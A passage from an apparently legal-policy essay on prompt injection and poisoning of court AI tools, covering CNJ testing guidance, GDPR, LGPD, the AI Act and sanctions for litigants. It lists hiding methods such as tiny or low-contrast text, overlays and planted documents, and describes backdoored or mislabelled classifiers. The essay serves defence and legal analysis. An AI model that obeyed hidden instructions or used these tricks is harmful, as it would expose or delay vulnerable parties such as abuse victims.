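CNJ wants courts to test both the model and the whole chain that handles a document. It lists test material such as tiny print, low contrast, comments, overlaid objects, text outside the page, misleading OCR and documents planted in search collections. It also warns that overly brief tests can create a false sense of security.

A simple calculation supports the warning. If a court tests 30 documents that contain one kind of hidden text and the text never changes the summary, the true failure rate could be almost 10%. Testing 30 documents for each of ten hiding methods would require 300 manipulated documents, plus another 300 harmless ones to check that the defences do not damage normal summaries. Because LLM answers vary, the court might summarise each document three times, which makes 1,800 summaries. Checking them at two minutes each would take a person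 60 hours.

The court would have to repeat the work whenever the model or the extraction software changed. Four rounds a year would take 240 hours for a single tool. A large court can spare the time, but a small one probably cannot, which is a good reason to test shared tools nationally. Each court would still have to test its own settings and extraction software.

Courts can run most tests on invented case files. Real files would be more realistic, but using them would expose the hospital letters and home addresses that the tests are meant to protect. The invented files should include poor scans, long attachments and old hidden text left by ordinary software, because a defence that works only on clean one-page documents may fail on real case files.

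## Legal duties of courts and penalties for manipulation

A court that never tests its classifier may be breaking the law, because data protection rules require whoever runs the software to keep personal data secure, including from litigants. Separate rules, most of them much older than the software, apply to people who manipulate it.

### Security duties under the GDPR

The GDPR's main duties fall on the controller, meaning whoever decides why and how to use the data. This is normally the court, or the law firm if it runs the tool. Under Article 5, the controller must keep data accurate, protect it against unlawful use and accidental loss, and be able to prove this. Article 32 requires security measures that match the risk and take account of cost and the state of technology. These measures include regular testing and keeping systems confidential, intact, available and resilient. Suppliers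 that process data for the court have the same security duty.

Neither article mentions prompt injection, but the standard for adequate security changes with technology. A court that gives raw PDFs to a summariser in late 2026 can hardly claim that instructions hidden in white text were unforeseeable. But a successful attack does not prove that the court broke the law. In Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite (2023), hackers had published tax data on millions of people in Bulgaria. The EU's Court of Justice held that a leak alone does not show that security was inadequate, but that the controller must prove it was adequate. A court without logs or test results would struggle to prove this.

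Police, prosecutors and criminal courts follow Directive 2016/680 instead of the GDPR when they deal with crimes. Its security and breach rules resemble the GDPR's, and it also requires logs of who consulted, changed or disclosed data. In the protection-order case, the GDPR covers the hospital letter in the civil court's file, while the directive covers a copy the police obtain for their investigation.

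Data protection authorities normally enforce these rules. To protect judges' independence, however, Article 55 of the GDPR gives these authorities no power over courts "acting in their judicial capacity", and the directive has a similar exception. The Court of Justice interprets the exception broadly and has applied it to a Dutch court that let journalists read case documents (X and Z v Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2022). An outside authority can probably inspect a court's payroll software, but not the classifier that labels its sealed files. Courts must still follow the rules, and a country can set up a supervisory body within its judiciary.

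### The LGPD and Resolution 615

Article 46 of Brazil's data protection law, the LGPD, imposes a similar security duty. Besides unauthorised access, loss and alteration, it covers any inappropriate or unlawful processing, which is broad enough to include a manipulated label. Controllers must notify the data protection authority and the people affected of incidents that could cause significant harm, normally within three working days. The LGPD does not cover data used only for criminal investigation or prosecution, which it leaves to separate legislation.

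CNJ's *Resolução Nº 615, de 11 de março de 2025* (2025) bars judges and staff from putting sealed documents into outside LLMs unless someone has first removed the identities or other safeguards effectively protect the data. It also requires courts to keep their data separate from that of a cloud provider's other customers, and to report "adverse events" to the judiciary's national AI committee within 72 hours of identifying them.

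The resolution also has rules that help against poisoning. Courts must prevent changes to training data before they use it, and keep a copy of the dataset behind each important version of a model. These copies would help a court find labels that a clerk changed later. The resolution also forbids courts from training models on sealed data unless they anonymise it first. Taken literally, this prevents courts from using sealed files to train a redaction model on which names to remove.

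Ramos Neto and colleagues argue that failure to detect prompt injection can violate the resolution. This would be too strict if it applied to every missed attempt, because no detector finds them all. The argument is more convincing when a court never checked for prompt injection. Enforcement is mild because the national committee can set deadlines for corrections and refer problems to other bodies, but its monitoring is not disciplinary.

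### What counts as a data breach

Article 4 of the GDPR defines a personal data breach as a security failure that leads to personal data being lost, destroyed, altered or exposed to someone who should not see it. Article 33 requires the controller to notify the supervisory authority within 72 hours of learning of a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. The controller must record every breach, including those it need not report.

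If a hidden instruction makes the confidentiality classifier label a sealed file "public" and the court publishes the file, this is clearly a breach. If the risk to the people in the file is high, Article 34 also requires the court to tell them without undue delay. This warning matters more to the woman in the protection-order case than the report to a regulator, because she may have to leave her home that day. It is less clear who should receive the report. Article 33 refers to the authority competent under Article 55, but the ordinary authority is not competent if the court was acting judicially. Unless the country has given this task to a judicial body, there may be nobody to notify.

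It is harder to determine whether a label that wrongly lowers a case's priority is a breach. A "routine" label on the woman's request is personal data, because it is information about her case. If a clerk secretly changes a stored label from "urgent" to "routine", the change is an unlawful alteration and therefore a breach. But if a backdoor makes the classifier choose "routine", nobody has altered or disclosed existing data. The false label conflicts with the accuracy rule in Article 5, and the court may have violated Article 32, but it could argue that no breach occurred. That would be odd, since she waits two weeks either way. Brazil's resolution avoids this problem because an adverse event includes harm to the system's operation or to the service, so a Brazilian court would have to report both the clerk's change and the backdoor's false label.

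An injection that fails is not a breach, because nothing has happened to the data, but the court has to establish that it failed. Judge Spader's court in Connecticut could be sure, since no AI had reviewed the filing. A court that had already used AI to summarise the file would have to check its logs. The CNJ's June technical note recommends that courts' incident procedures cover even documents that are only suspected of being contaminated. This is sensible because an instruction that fails against one tool may work against another.

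### Which court tools the AI Act calls high-risk

The EU's AI Act imposes stricter duties on "high-risk" systems, which Annex III lists by their intended use. Point 8(a) covers systems that help judicial authorities research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a specific case. Article 6(3) exempts a listed system if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task. A system that profiles people, for example by automatically evaluating their behaviour, is not exempt.

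Suppliers decide for themselves whether their AI systems count as high risk. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) have sections on this self-assessment and on attempts to get around the rules.

*Administration of justice and democratic processes*, from the Commission's AI Act Service Desk, gives examples for courts. The table compares them with the risk categories in Brazil's resolution.

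| Use | EU AI Act | Resolution 615 |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting a judgment | High-risk | Low risk if the judge directs and finalises the text, high if the system reaches the legal conclusion |
| Sorting claims by type of case | Exempt, unless the system also assesses admissibility | Low risk if supervised |
| Searching evidence | Not high-risk if the system does not evaluate the evidence | High risk if the system weighs the evidence |
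| Summarising the parties' arguments | Probably high-risk | Low risk if supervised |
| Redacting decisions | Not high-risk | Low risk |

The entry on summaries is an inference. The AI Act Service Desk does not consider speech transcription high-risk, but warns that this could change if the system also summarises or selects the key arguments, as the summariser in the protection-order case does.

The examples do not mention urgency triage. A court could call it preparatory, like sorting claims by type, but deciding that a request can wait two weeks requires judging how much danger the woman is in. If the classifier bases that judgment on the former partner's behaviour, it may also be profiling him.

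It is also unclear whether the confidentiality classifier's task is administrative or judicial. Assigning cases to judges is administrative, according to the AI Act Service Desk, but that could change if the system also assesses whether a hearing should be public. Deciding whether a party may read a page of the file seems at least as judicial as that assessment.

### Article 15 and the wait until December 2027

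Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and secure throughout their use. They must resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to change their outputs or performance. Where appropriate, suppliers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to several kinds of attack:

- poisoning of training data or of ready-made components;
- inputs designed to make the model err, including evasion;
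- attacks on confidentiality;
- exploitation of flaws in the model.

The article does not name prompt injection, but a petition with a hidden instruction is an input designed to make a model err. The term "unauthorised third parties" should cover litigants, because a litigant may be authorised to file documents but not to manipulate the court's software. The term fits a dishonest clerk less well, although the list of attacks is not limited to those by unauthorised third parties. The phrase "where appropriate" leaves suppliers a lot of discretion, and the article sets no minimum detection rate.

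These duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law in force since 27 July, postponed them. They will now apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027, as the law firm Cuatrecasas explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Until then, people whose data is in court files have to rely mainly on the GDPR, which the amendment does not change.

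The amendment also makes compliance easier for some suppliers, because a product that meets certain conditions under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will count as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements. The Commission's AI Office will be the only supervisor of some systems whose provider also built the underlying general-purpose model, but not of systems for the administration of justice.

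### Redaction as an ancillary task

Recital 61 of the AI Act, which the German data protection firm DATUREX reproduces, excludes "purely ancillary administrative activities", such as anonymising judicial decisions and documents, from the high-risk category. Recitals explain a law but are not binding. Anonymisation would probably fall outside the category even without this recital, because removing names does not involve interpreting facts or law.

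There are good reasons for the exclusion. A court usually redacts a decision after making it, so a mistake cannot change who wins, and heavier duties might discourage courts from publishing. But the high-risk rules are meant to protect fundamental rights, including privacy. Nobody can undo the publication of the woman's name, whereas a judge can correct a bad draft before signing it. Some victims who expect such mistakes may decide not to go to court, which would also affect the administration of justice.

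Redaction tools still have to comply with data protection law. NAV points out that anonymising a text is processing under the GDPR, so the security duty in Article 32 applies. But the duties on poisoning and evasion in Article 15 of the AI Act do not. If redaction counts as part of the court's judicial work, the ordinary data protection authority cannot enforce Article 32. The exclusion therefore leaves a classifier that can seriously affect privacy outside the strictest rules. A court can partly fill the gap by writing Article 15's requirements into its contract with the supplier.

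Brazil's resolution has a similar weakness. It rates anonymisation as low risk, but its criteria for revising the risk list include harm that is hard to reverse and data that easily identifies people. By those criteria, a redaction tool belongs in a higher category.

### Fitting hidden text into Brazilian law

CIJMG, the advisory centre of the Minas Gerais courts, applies three existing rules to hidden instructions. In its summary, Acre's state court says these rules apply "em tese", or in theory (TJAC, 2026). This caution is justified because some of the rules fit hidden instructions poorly.

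Bad-faith litigation is the legal category that best fits manipulating a classifier. Under Article 80 of the code of civil procedure, it includes using a case to pursue an illegal aim. A court can fine the party responsible 1% to 10% of the claim's value and order it to compensate the other side for its losses.

The second category is an act against the dignity of justice, which CIJMG compares to contempt of court in English-speaking countries. Article 77 allows a fine of up to 20% of the claim's value for obstructing court orders or unlawfully changing the state of the property or right in dispute. Hidden text in a petition does not obviously do either. The Parauapebas court still relied on this category, according to the law firm ECIJA's *Judicial Prompt Injection* (2026).

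Under Article 347 of the penal code, a person commits procedural fraud by artificially changing the state of a place, thing or person during a pending case to mislead a judge or expert. The penalty is three months to two years' detention and a fine. CIJMG considers the document a "thing" and the AI a way of misleading the judge.

The Parauapebas case shows how uncertain a conviction would be. In a case study in CONPEDI's *Direito, governança e novas tecnologias IV* (2026), Santos stresses that the hidden text was addressed to an AI, not to the judge or the defendant. If the lawyers wanted to weaken the defendant's reply, they were not trying to mislead a judge. The text was also in the petition that opened the case, so their defence could argue that no case was pending when they wrote it.

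A clerk who falsifies training labels could face a clearer and much heavier charge under Article 313-A of the penal code. It sets a prison term of two to twelve years for authorised officials who enter false data into public systems for gain or to cause harm.

### The inherent powers of US courts

US judges have inherent powers to control their own proceedings. These powers do not depend on a specific statute, so judges can use them without deciding whether a PDF counts as a "thing" under one. In Chambers v. NASCO (1991), the Supreme Court confirmed that federal courts can use these powers to punish bad-faith conduct, even if other rules also cover some of it. State courts have similar powers. The flexibility of these powers suits new kinds of misconduct, but it gives people less warning of what the penalty will be.

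Under Goodyear v. Haeger (2017), a federal court that uses these powers to compensate one side for its legal fees can award only the fees that the misconduct caused. For a failed injection, those fees might cover little more than finding and reporting the text. Spader's penalty, the loss of electronic filing, did not require the judge to calculate anyone's losses.

### Intent, the client and failed attempts

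US courts generally must find bad faith before punishing someone under their inherent powers. CIJMG assumes intent, although hidden text can have innocent causes. Its suggestion that the judge first ask the filer about hidden instructions is more useful. A filer who admits the problem and withdraws the document may only have been careless, while one who denies it, or hides more text as Elliott did in Connecticut, gives the judge much better evidence of intent.

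Courts can also punish carelessness without calling it fraud. Under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, anyone who signs a filing certifies that they made a reasonable inquiry and have no improper purpose. A judge could penalise a lawyer for failing to check a file for hidden text, without proving who put it there. This is fairer when several people worked on the document, as long as the penalty is much smaller than the one for planting an instruction.

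It is also unclear whether the client or the lawyer should pay. The lawyer controls the document, and the client may never have opened it. But Article 77 exempts lawyers from its fine and requires the judge to refer them to the bar. This exemption may be why CIJMG's defensive prompt provides for fining the party, and it makes the fine on the Parauapebas lawyers easier to challenge. Under Brazil's statute on the legal profession, lawyers share liability for an abusive lawsuit only if they colluded with the client, which must be proved in a separate action. This protects lawyers from hasty accusations, but it can leave an innocent client having to pay.

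The judges in Parauapebas and Connecticut both punished attempts that had changed nothing. Brazil's bad-faith rules can support this because they separate the fine, which punishes the conduct, from compensation, which depends on actual loss. Procedural fraud likewise requires an aim to mislead a judge, but the attempt need not succeed. Even a failed attempt burdens the opponent, who may pay an expert to examine the file, and the court, which has to hold a hearing about it.

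### Whether penalties deter

The best argument that penalties deter manipulation is that a signed filing stays on record and a lawyer caught manipulating the court's software can lose the right to practise. Under Article 966 of Brazil's code of civil procedure, the loser can also ask a court to set aside a judgment that the winner obtained through deceit, normally within two years. But the loser would have to show that the deceit affected the result, which is difficult without a record of what the AI received.

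The argument on the other side is that a skilled manipulation may never come to light. Suppose the court detects an attempt with probability p, an undetected attempt raises the chance of winning by q, and the claim is worth V. With a fine of 10% of the claim, manipulation pays in purely financial terms if

(1 − p) × q × V > p × 0.1 × V

Because V cancels out, a larger claim does not make the fine a better deterrent. If the court detects half of all attempts, manipulation is profitable only if it raises the chance of winning by more than ten percentage points. If the court detects one in ten, just over one point is enough. For most lawyers, the threat to their career would outweigh the potential gain, but a party without a lawyer has no licence to lose. If a case has no monetary value, the fine for bad faith is at most ten times the minimum wage, or about R$16,000 in 2026. That might not deter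 a man determined to find his former partner.

No study appears to have measured whether the Brazilian fines changed anyone's behaviour. Courts were still reporting new discoveries in November, six months after the Parauapebas judgment, but the published totals do not show how many of those filings were made after it. Fines probably work best against people who copy a crude trick from the news, because courts have learned to look for white text. They give a more careful lawyer a reason to stop hiding instructions and test visible wording on a copy of the classifier, which the other side could at least read and answer.
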